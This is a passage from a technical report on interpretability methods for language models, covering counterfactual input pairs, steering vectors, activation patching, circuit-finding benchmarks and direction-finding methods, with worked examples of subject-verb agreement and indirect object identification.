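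Mixed directions are enough for reconstruction but not for steering, because adding the first one would change length along with number. To find the combination that changes only number, researchers would need the labeled examples they were trying to do without.

Sparsity rules out the mixture because it needs more non-zero entries:

| What changes in the pair | Entries with separate directions | Entries with mixed directions |
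|---|---|---|
| number only | 1 | 2 |
| length only | 1 | 2 |
| both, by different amounts | 2 | 2 |

If the three kinds of pair are equally common, the separate directions need 1.3 entries on average and the mixed ones need 2, so only the separate directions meet a limit of 1.3. If number and length always changed together and by equal amounts, the mixed directions would need one entry instead of two, and the method would select them. The pairs must therefore include some that change only number and some that change only length.

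Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every best solution recovers the direction of each varying property up to order and scale. The directions are therefore unlabeled, and each can have the wrong length or point backwards. To learn what each one does, a researcher has to add them to the model's activations one at a time and read the output.

The pairs can be far from minimal. If ten properties vary, nine could change in every pair, as long as each property stays fixed in some of the pairs. Other conditions are harder to meet or verify. The limit $\beta$ must equal the true average number of changed properties, which is unknown for real text. The proof also assumes that changes vary continuously in size, but grammatical number has only two values. Joshi and colleagues point to a weaker condition that would also be enough.

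They tested the method on the final-layer activations of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some of the datasets contain single words and vary known properties, such as English to French or masculine to feminine. The others are collections of real text, including Bias in Bios, which consists of short biographies labeled with gender and profession. The score measures how well the learned dimensions correlate with the true labels, where 1 is a perfect match up to order and scale. For Gemma, the results include these:

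| Dataset | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | GemmaScope (ordinary SAE) | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| two correlated properties | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage over ordinary SAEs is largest for correlated properties, the case the theory was designed for. On refusal, the two perform almost equally well, and a classifier with access to labels does much better than both. So the method does best where the researchers controlled what could change, and its lead is smaller on the behaviors for which clean pairs are hardest to write.

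The directions also transferred to new words. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations moved the activations for household objects towards their French counterparts more accurately than directions from ordinary SAEs did. Joshi and colleagues also had Gemma continue prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced" and counted the pronouns. Their gender direction needed less strength than GemmaScope's to produce texts with mostly female pronouns. However, they had picked that direction by its correlation with gender labels, so this test involved some supervision.

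Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can form pairs by drawing two prompts at random, but their experiments on real text used existing contrast pairs and so did not test this. Two random prompts probably differ in almost every property, so the limit on non-zero entries would be of little use.

### Changing the activation instead of the text

For some properties, no second text can exist. In the sentence "The skater the officers love ___ happy", a model has to fill in "is" or "are". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". A researcher may want to know what the model would predict if it treated the verb as inside the clause, but rewriting the sentence to put the verb there would change its structure and most of its other properties.

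Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, keep the sentence and construct the counterfactual activation directly. Their method, AlterRep, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell from a word's activation whether the word is inside a relative clause.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from the activations and train another classifier on what is left. Repeat until there are eight directions, all at right angles to each other.
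3. Split the activation $h$ at the missing verb into its components along these directions and a remainder $h^{N}$.
4. Keep the remainder, and set the sign of each component so that every classifier gives the desired answer.

If each direction $w$ has length 1, the two counterfactual activations are

$$h^{\text{inside}} = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w, \qquad h^{\text{outside}} = h^{N} - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w.$$

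The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and Ravfogel and colleagues use 4. If the component along one direction is −0.5, it becomes 2 in the first version and −2 in the second. With $\alpha = 1$, flipping a component would change its sign but not its size.

The method assumes that the eight directions carry only information about relative clauses, so its training data still have to be well controlled. Ravfogel and colleagues used templates to generate sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies." "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence, so the classifiers cannot rely on the word. All verbs are in the past tense to keep information about agreement out of the directions, since most English verbs have the same past-tense form for singular and plural.

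They tested the method on BERT, a masked language model, with sentences from Marvin and Linzen's collection and similar ones. When the noun in the relative clause differed in number from the subject, the "inside" activation should make the model agree with the wrong noun. In the middle layers of BERT-base, it raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The "outside" activation lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. On sentences the model had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points.

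Three controls support the interpretation. The intervention had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both were plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Ten random subspaces of the same size did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so they are not entirely specific to one type.

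Even the largest effect left the correct verb with most of the probability. Part of the information may lie outside the eight directions, or the later layers may recover it from other words. Because the classifiers are linear and the model is not, Ravfogel and colleagues advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones. Flipping and enlarging eight components may also produce a combination that no sentence would, whereas a patched activation comes from a real input.

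### Contrasts built from clue words

AutoLexSteer, the method that contrasts lists of clues from a guessing game, also automates the choice of words. Wang, Cowley and colleagues start with a target word such as "bank" and search WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, for related source words such as "treasury". GPT-4o then removes unsuitable candidates. The steering vector is the average difference between the last-token activations of the "bank" lists and those of the "treasury" lists.

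The method assumes that the clues make the model represent the word they point to, and that the clues shared by the lists hold the topic constant. One filter checks part of this by training a classifier on the model's final-layer activations to tell the two kinds of list apart, then rejecting contrasts that the classifier separates poorly. Abstract words such as "ambiguity" and "luck" tended to do worse. Like the filter in the DeepSeek experiment, this filter selects contrasts by how the model responds to them, so the results describe concepts that the model already distinguishes well.

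The main test uses unfinished sentences. Llama 3.1 8B completes "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury", and the vector is meant to change this to "bank". GPT-4o is again the judge and rates the shift from 0 to 2. Over 15 target words, sentences like this one, which call for the source word, scored 0.66 on average, less than a partial shift. Sentences that already suggested the target word scored 1.28, and unrelated ones 0.18. As a baseline, Wang, Cowley and colleagues subtracted the vector for "treasury" from the vector for "bank", both taken before the first layer. This scored only 0.21 on the sentences that called for the source word and made the output much less fluent.

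Averaging the vectors for five source words raised the score from 0.66 to 0.79. The averaged vector also worked to some extent on related words not used to build it, with a score of 0.59. This is evidence that it captures more than the difference between two particular words.

The same procedure can produce vectors for behaviors, but then people have to choose the source words. To steer from flattery towards honesty, Wang, Cowley and colleagues contrasted clues for "honest" with clues for "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". On prompts in which a user makes a leading claim, this vector raised the score from 0.39 to 1.54. Contrastive activation addition, a standard recipe that takes its pairs from multiple-choice questions, reached 1.24. The clue vector also caused less disagreement with harmless opinions that gave no reason to disagree, scoring 0.30 against 0.62.

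The result is surprisingly good for pairs that contain no examples of honest or sycophantic behavior. But GPT-4o wrote the clues, checked them and rated the outputs, so a misunderstanding of a concept could affect every stage. Wang, Cowley and colleagues compared the ratings with human judgments on 200 items and found agreement of 0.87. They describe the results for behaviors as preliminary.

### Searching for the input

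Researchers can also use an optimizer to find the wording. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, starts from a steering vector that makes a model answer in German and searches for a string of tokens that has the same effect when added after the prompt. The optimizer adjusts the string to bring the model's activations as close as possible to those the steering vector produces.

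The prompt with the string and the prompt without it then form a pair. Akar subtracted the activations for the prompt without the string from those for the prompt with it to get a new steering vector, and tested this method on 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B. Using a separate vector for each prompt produced German answers in 50% of cases at the lower of two strengths and 63% at the higher. Using one vector averaged over all the prompts raised these rates to 67% and 80%. Averaging probably removes features specific to each string, as it removes features specific to single nouns in agreement pairs.

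Both members of such a pair contain the same prompt, but one also contains the added string, which makes it longer and is usually unreadable. The method also still needs contrast pairs, because the steering vector that guides the search came from German questions with German answers and English questions with English answers. Any confound in those pairs becomes part of the search's target, and a successful search reproduces it.

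Akar also tried stricter pairs for the original vector, with the question always in English and only the answer in German or English. With Qwen3-1.7B, the optimized strings then succeeded on 83% of prompts instead of 80%, a difference of one prompt. With Gemma-2-2B, they succeeded on 53% with either kind of pair. Cleaner pairs gave no clear benefit for making a model answer in German. The test recorded only the language of the answer, so it could not show whether the looser pairs caused more side effects.

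### What each substitute needs and which confounds remain

None of these methods removes the need for control over the data. They move it to a different place:

| Substitute | What researchers must supply | Which confounds can remain |
|---|---|---|
| pairs written by a language model | a clear instruction and filters | differences that no filter checks, and imbalances that the filters create |
| matched examples | labeled examples on both sides and a suitable measure of distance | any difference that all the closest matches share |
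| Sparse Shift Autoencoder | many pairs with varied combinations of changes | properties that always change together |
| AlterRep | labeled words in closely matched sentences | anything else that the classifiers use to separate the two groups |
| AutoLexSteer | target words, a dictionary and, for behaviors, hand-picked source words | associations of the clue words, and errors by the model that writes and judges them |
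| optimized inputs | an existing steering vector | confounds of that vector, and effects of the added string |

Almost all of these substitutes fail when another property always changes together with the intended one. If every refusal in a dataset answers a harmful request, matching cannot find a refusal of a harmless one, and nothing in the data would lead a sparse autoencoder to separate refusal from harmfulness. AlterRep's classifiers would use both properties. A language model could write the missing examples, so generated pairs are the only substitute here that can readily add new combinations of properties. AutoLexSteer can also separate the two properties if its clue lists do not mention harm, but only if the model does not associate refusal with harm anyway.

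A sparse autoencoder suits researchers who have varied but messy pairs, while AlterRep suits those studying a property that has reliable labels but no natural second text. Patching transfers every difference between two inputs, so generated pairs with few edits are usually safer for it than matched examples with different wording.

Testing a substitute for clean pairs often requires clean pairs. Joshi and colleagues measured the accuracy of their steering vectors on held-out pairs that differed in one property, and Ravfogel and colleagues used agreement sentences with known answers. Without such pairs, researchers can test a vector on text in which the confounds are likely to differ. For instance, Venkatesh and Kurapath evaluated theirs on 50 new prompts, some with a different topic or genre. A vector that works only on the original topics probably represents something about those topics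 as well as the trait.

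## Locating a behaviour by copying activations between the two inputs

Most activation patches change the model's prediction only partly, so researchers need a score for partial effects. They must also choose which run to copy from and decide when the parts of the model they have found are enough to explain the behaviour. Each choice affects which parts a study reports as important.

### Scoring a patch

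Researchers usually call the original input "clean" and its counterpart "corrupted", even if the counterpart is an equally ordinary sentence. For example, the clean input could be the IOI prompt in which John gives an apple to Mary, and the corrupted input the version with the roles exchanged. A search through the model then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean input, save its activations, and record the logit difference, here "Mary" minus "John".
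2. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the same difference, again "Mary" minus "John".
3. Choose one place, such as the output of an attention head. Run the corrupted input again, overwrite the activation there with the saved one, and record the new difference.
4. Compute what share of the gap between the first two runs the patch has closed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other place, average over many pairs, and rank the places by their scores.

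Writing LD for the logit difference, the share in step 4 is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted input and 1 after patching. The gap between the two inputs is 5, and the patch raised the difference by 3, so the score is 3/5, meaning the patch restored 60% of the original preference. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the preference completely. Scores can also be negative or exceed 1.

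If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ on some pair, the denominator of that pair's score is close to zero and the score can be very large. Gidi and colleagues average the logit differences over their examples before dividing, so one such pair has little influence.

A patch can score highly without restoring the right computation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference simply by damaging the model. In the example, the corrupted run gives "John" a logit 2 higher than "Mary". A patch that only made the two logits equal would move the difference from −2 to 0 and score 40%. Checking the logits separately helps to show whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" merely fell.

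They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because each part of the model adds to the logits, and how much an addition changes a probability depends on the starting probability. By their estimate, raising a logit by 2 could increase a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is even less suitable for a search, since a patch that closes most of the gap without changing the top answer would count as having no effect.

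### Copying in either direction

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain the behaviour.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose that parts A and B both feed into a third part, C, which determines the output. In an AND arrangement, C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. In an OR arrangement, one of them is enough. Patching A alone then gives these results:

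| Arrangement | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | no effect, because B is still corrupted | the behavior breaks |
| OR | the behavior returns | no effect, because B is still clean |

Patching B gives the same pattern, while patching C has an effect in both directions. A researcher who used only denoising would miss A and B in the AND arrangement, and one who used only noising would miss them in the OR arrangement.

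Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted inputs are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words (the vectors with which their tokens enter the first layer) are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects what the head and the embeddings contributed in the clean run. So even if restoring a late activation recovers the behaviour, the earlier parts may still be important.

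In agreement pairs, neither input is really corrupted, and the same parts can form both an AND and an OR. Suppose two heads can each signal a plural subject, and the model predicts "are" if at least one of them does. Copying either head's activation from the plural run into the singular run is enough to produce "are", so the heads form an OR for "are". A researcher who wants to produce "is" in the plural run has to replace both heads' activations with those from the singular run, so the heads form an AND for "is".

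When a dataset includes every pair in both orders, as CausalGym does, a single average can hide a difference between the orders. An average score of 50% for a head could mean that it restores half of the preference in each order, or all of it in one order and none in the other. Separate averages for the two orders would distinguish these cases.

### Backup components

OR arrangements also occur in real models. When researchers disable one of the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the remaining name into the output of an IOI prompt, other heads that normally contribute little partly compensate. These backup heads make the original head look less important than it is.

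Backup components usually make up for only part of the effect lost when a component is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. The head would still show up in a sweep, but it could rank below a head that adds 1 and has no backup.

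Replacing several attention heads together can reveal whether they compensate for one another. If replacing either of two heads alone lowers the model's score by 0.6, but replacing both lowers it by 4, each was compensating for the other. Testing every combination is impossible even in a small model, so researchers need some idea of which heads might work together.

### A second input or random noise

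Researchers can also corrupt an input by adding random noise to the embeddings of its important words, instead of writing a counterpart. This would remove the need for pairs if both methods identified the same parts of the model.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two approaches. One experiment ran GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and corrupted only the second mention of the giver. For the prompt about Mary and John, one version replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which exchanges their roles. The other kept "John" but added Gaussian noise to its embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

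The noise disrupted the task, lowering the average probability of the correct name from 0.481 to 0.129. The replacement changed the correct answer, and the original name's probability was only about 0.03.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The two methods detected different sets of heads. When they measured effects by probability, token replacement detected three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Token replacement also detected one of the three main heads that copy the correct name, while noise detected none.

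Head 10 in the first layer normally helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling that the name has occurred twice. With noise, the head wrongly appeared harmful, both by probability and by a measure of the change in the whole output distribution. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, perhaps because the head reads the noisy embedding directly.

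On clean prompts, the heads that copy the correct name directed an average of 0.58 of their attention to it. When replacement exchanged the names' roles, these heads kept the same pattern but attended to the new answer. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the values in the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, the normalized score was 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise. So the noise had disrupted more than the information about who was giving the apple.

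The two methods also gave different results about where models recall facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that this happens mainly in feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", restoring five adjacent blocks at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. When they varied the number of blocks restored, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

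Researchers cannot correct for this by assuming that noise always exaggerates the concentration. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement produced a concentration up to four times as sharp as noise did.

In a fourth task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The replacement changes "45" to "01", so almost any two digits are a correct completion. With logit difference as the metric, replacement and noise each identified five helpful heads, three of which were the same. Noise also identified three harmful heads. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability instead, noise identified one of these three, head 1 in layer 6, as helpful.

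Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because it gives the model a familiar kind of input, and suggest noise only where no suitable replacement exists. The strongest evidence that noise causes abnormal behavior comes from the attention patterns. Agreement with the known IOI circuit is weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues found that circuit using sentences with real names rather than noise. Zhang and Nanda copied activations only in the denoising direction and call their explanation tentative. Still, their results are a good reason to build counterfactual pairs, even though noise is easier to produce.

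### Comparing methods for finding circuits

Ranking single heads is only a first step towards finding a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together carry out a task. A connection, or edge, carries the output of one part to another. In path patching, researchers patch a single connection by changing what a later part receives from an earlier one and leaving everything else alone. This can distinguish a part that affects the model's output directly from one that affects it only through another part.

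MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a property within activations. Besides IOI, the tasks are addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. The color prompts state the answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", so the model only has to choose the right letter.

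The four main models differ greatly in what they can do:

| Model | Color questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 74% | 62% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100% | 30% | 33% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

Researchers worked out the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, but the model fails at the other tasks discussed in this report. It can't add, for example, so searching it for an addition circuit would be pointless.

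To test a proposed circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace the activations outside it with those from the counterfactual input. If the circuit contains what the model needs, the prediction should hardly change. They measure this with faithfulness, which compares the circuit $C$ with the full model $N$ and with an empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every part has its replacement activation:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

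Here $m$ is the logit difference. If $m$ is 3 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 80%. The formula is the same as the normalized score for a single patch, but the researcher keeps a whole circuit intact and replaces everything else.

A circuit can always become more faithful by including more of the model, so a single value says little about the method that found it. Mueller and colleagues therefore ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness against the share of edges, $k$, and compute two areas:

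$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance increases with any departure from the full model, so its best value is 0.

The two measures differ because some parts of a model lower the score of the correct answer. GPT-2 small, for instance, has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in IOI. A circuit that omits them might reach a faithfulness of 1.2, meaning that it performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. This would raise its score on the first measure but incur a penalty of 0.2 at that circuit size on the second.

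Both integrals weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the range, although researchers usually want much smaller ones. A method that is excellent at 1% of the edges but mediocre at 60% can score below one with the opposite strengths, so the full curve is more informative than the area.

Faithfulness also doesn't show whether a method found the right edges, since several circuits may perform equally well. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained another model to solve IOI with a circuit they specified in advance. They score methods on it by AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. However, a circuit imposed during training may be tidier than one a model develops by itself.

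Two families of methods performed best on this track. One is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. If $h(s)$ and $h(b)$ are the activations in the source and base runs, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx \big(h(s) - h(b)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h},$$

where the gradient $\partial m / \partial h$ describes how $m$ responds to a small change in the activation. A few runs of the model are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. A refined version averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, because a gradient at one point can be misleading if the effect levels off.

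The other successful approach is mask optimization, which gives each part or connection an adjustable weight and trains the weights so that a small circuit reproduces the behaviour. Because the weights are trained together, the method can account for AND and OR arrangements. Connections ranked by patching each one separately may form a poor circuit even if every patch is exact, because the effects of single patches don't simply add up.

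### An agreement circuit during training

Studies of subject-verb agreement from 2026 combine several of these tests. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of one Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten versions with 410 million that started from different random values. They adapted CausalGym's templates to produce pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They used 400 pairs to find parts of the circuit and another 192 to test them.

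Their basic measure is the agreement gap $G$, the average log probability of the base input's verb minus that of the source input's verb. For a proposed circuit $C$, they compute

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

$G^b$ and $G^s$ are the gaps when the model reads the base and source inputs normally. To test whether the circuit is necessary, Yao and colleagues replace its activations with their average over many singular and plural inputs. This removes the difference in grammatical number but keeps what the sentences have in common. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they insert the activations from the other member of the pair.

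At the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had a gap of 3.48 on the base inputs and −3.48 on the source inputs. Averaging out the activations in the circuit that Yao and colleagues proposed reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit was 78% necessary, meaning that the gap shrank by 78% without it. Swapping the circuit's activations across pairs moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, so it was 83% sufficient, meaning that the swap moved the gap 83% of the way to −3.48.

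This circuit contains only one attention head and 18 neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward blocks). Ten of the neurons, at the subject, respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons adjust the choice there. Some of these eight favor the correct form, but others disfavor it.

The model chose the right verb for both members of 99.0% of the pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and for 94.8% at the end of training. The mechanism changed much more than these scores did. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons had switched to the new route. None of the models Yao and colleagues examined had the same three leading heads at step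 2,000 and at the end.

The number of neurons needed at the subject also tended to fall during training, though not steadily. Yao and colleagues measured this by taking the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. In the larger model, the group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Two of the smaller models needed many more neurons again after sudden failures in their training. A map of the agreement circuit at one point in training may therefore be wrong later, even if the model still chooses the right verbs.

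The final circuit also worked on sentences outside the templates. It was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient on 80 examples from Wikipedia, for which Yao and colleagues wrote the counterparts by hand. But it failed on templates with an added adverb. The researchers chose some candidate neurons by hand and do not claim that the circuit is complete. They also left out the first feed-forward block because averaging out its activations at the subject disrupted the whole model. The circuit mainly explains how information about number moves from the subject to the verb, not how the model first detects it.

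### What agreement circuits share across languages

Gidi and colleagues patched every attention head in six models from five families, using their conjugation prompts in 29 languages. This produced a map of head scores for each language in each model. They then correlated the maps of different languages to see whether the same heads mattered.

The maps were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject. The similarity was strongest when the score measured the contrast between two verb endings, and weaker when it measured only the rise in the correct answer's logit. The maps for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change, were much less similar to the others.

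In English, "I speak" and "you speak" use the same verb form, but "she speaks" has its own ending. In every model, the English maps became more similar to those of languages with richer agreement when the prompts used the third-person singular. The shared heads therefore seem to depend on whether the verb has to change, not just on which language the model is processing. But the correlations use absolute scores, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match.

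Gidi and colleagues also examined where the important heads attend when the model predicts the ending. In languages with agreement, about 29% of these heads' attention went to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without it. For heads that were important in two languages, the attention profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each profile has only three numbers, the shares of attention to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and the third is usually by far the largest. If the measure was cosine similarity, even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement would score 0.98. The difference in attention to the pronoun is more informative. The study covered only attention heads, so it cannot show whether neurons like those in Yao and colleagues' circuit are also shared.

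### Finding circuits from paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues object that circuits found by patching depend on how researchers design the second input, and that good pairs are expensive to make. Their alternative, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks heads from paraphrases of the same prompt:

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each.
2. For every paraphrase, compute how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect performance on the task. Average these gradients over the five paraphrases.
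3. Within each layer, treat the attention weights and the feed-forward weights as separate blocks. For each block, use singular value decomposition to find a few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size.
4. Score each head by its share of these directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients of its block point the same way.

The idea is that gradients from different wordings share whatever the task requires, while the effects of particular words mostly average out. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, including three agreement tasks, the method performed about as well as attribution patching or better. When each method could select only ten heads, it beat all three versions of attribution patching on four of the six tasks in the main comparison, including one agreement task. On IOI, all of its top ten heads were in the known 26-head circuit.

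The method still needs some contrasts. For many tasks, the gradients come from the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so researchers have to specify the wrong one. The evaluation also relies on clean and corrupted pairs, because Zhang and colleagues judge a ranking by how much patching its top heads changes the model's performance. They describe this test in one place as copying corrupted activations into the clean run and in another as the reverse. The direction can change which heads appear important, as AND and OR arrangements show.

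Paraphrases can also leave a confound in place, for instance if every wording of an agreement task has the same two answers. Zhang and colleagues' method can reduce the work of finding candidates, but testing them still requires pairs.

### Only the difference is visible

As the prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden illustrated, patching can find only parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In their IOI experiments, when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the giver, patching missed at least two of the three main heads that copy the correct name. When they changed the two names in the first clause, patching found all three heads under five of the six combinations of corruption method and measure. However, it found none of the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, which had been prominent in the earlier experiment.

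Agreement pairs have a similar limitation. The subject is in the same place in "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", so the model can find it the same way in both runs. Patching the output of the head that carries the subject's number changes the verb, because that output differs between the runs. But this does not show what makes the head attend to "key" or "keys" rather than "cabinet".

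A different pair could help, such as "Near the cabinets the key" and "The cabinets near the key". In both, "key" is singular and "cabinets" is plural, but the subject is "key" in the first, which calls for "is", and "cabinets" in the second, which calls for "are". The word order also changes, so a researcher would need further pairs to separate the role of a noun from its position.

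## Scoring methods that claim to find a property in the activations

Copying a whole activation can show that it carries the subject's number, but the same vector also encodes the noun itself, its position and other information. Researchers have proposed several methods for isolating the part that carries one property, usually as a single direction. They can test a method with counterfactual pairs by copying only the part the method identifies from the source run and checking whether the model gives the source's answer.

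### Patching along one direction

Write $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ for the base and source activations, as before, and let $a$ be a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h^*(b,s) = h(b) + \big(h(s)\cdot a - h(b)\cdot a\big)\,a.$$

Each dot product gives an activation's component along $a$. The formula replaces the base activation's component with the source activation's and leaves everything orthogonal to $a$ unchanged.

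Suppose that activations have only two numbers, with $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h(b) = (1, 3)$ and $h(s) = (8, 4)$. The components along $a$ are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 for the base and 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 for the source, a difference of 5. The patched activation is therefore

$$(1, 3) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 7).$$

The patched activation's component along $a$ is now 8, as in the source. Its component along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is still 1, as in the base activation, although the source's is −4. Copying the whole source vector would have changed both components.

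The direction needs length 1 because it appears twice in the formula, so doubling its length would make the shift four times as large. For the same reason, reversing its sign changes nothing, so a method only has to find the line along which singular and plural differ, not which end is plural. The source run also determines the size of the shift, whereas a researcher who adds a steering vector has to choose the size.

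### Seven ways to choose the direction

In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues use this patch to compare seven ways of choosing $a$:

| Method | What it uses | Direction it returns |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | pairs, and the model's output after each patch | the one whose patch makes the source's answer most probable |
| linear probe | activations with labels | the weights of a classifier that predicts the label |
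| difference-in-means | activations with labels | one group's mean minus the other's |
| linear discriminant analysis | activations with labels | the same difference, adjusted for how activations vary within the groups |
| principal component analysis (PCA) | activations without labels | the one along which activations vary most |
| k-means | activations without labels | the difference between the centers of two clusters |
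| random baseline | nothing | a random one |

DAS starts from a random direction, patches along it, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. If $P_a$ is the model's prediction after a patch along $a$, and $y_s$ is the source's answer, DAS solves

$$\min_{a}\; -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_a(y_s \mid b, s).$$

None of the other methods uses the model's output, so a probe may find a direction that later layers ignore. PCA's leading component captures grammatical number only if number causes more variation than anything else in the sentences. If the choice of noun causes more, the component may separate guards from authors instead of singulars from plurals.

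### The log odds-ratio

To score a patch, Arora and colleagues take the logarithm of the same odds ratio that Yamakoshi and colleagues used for Winograd pairs. With $y_b$ for the base's answer and $P^*$ for probabilities after the patch, the log odds-ratio is

$$\log\left(\frac{P(y_b)}{P(y_s)} \cdot \frac{P^*(y_s)}{P^*(y_b)}\right).$$

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before the patch, and 0.2 and 0.4 after it. The first fraction is 6 and the second is 2, so the score is ln 12, or about 2.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative score means it strengthened the original answer.

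The score can be high even when the patch doesn't change the model's answer. If "is" were 900 times as probable as "are" before the patch and 75 times as probable after it, the score would also be ln 12, but the model would still answer "is".

For each of the 29 tasks, Arora and colleagues use 400 training examples to find a direction at every layer and sentence region, then score each direction on 100 test examples. They keep the best region in each layer and average over the layers, since the residual stream is a bottleneck and a good method should succeed in every layer. Picking the best region on the test examples raises every method's score slightly, but random directions still score close to zero.

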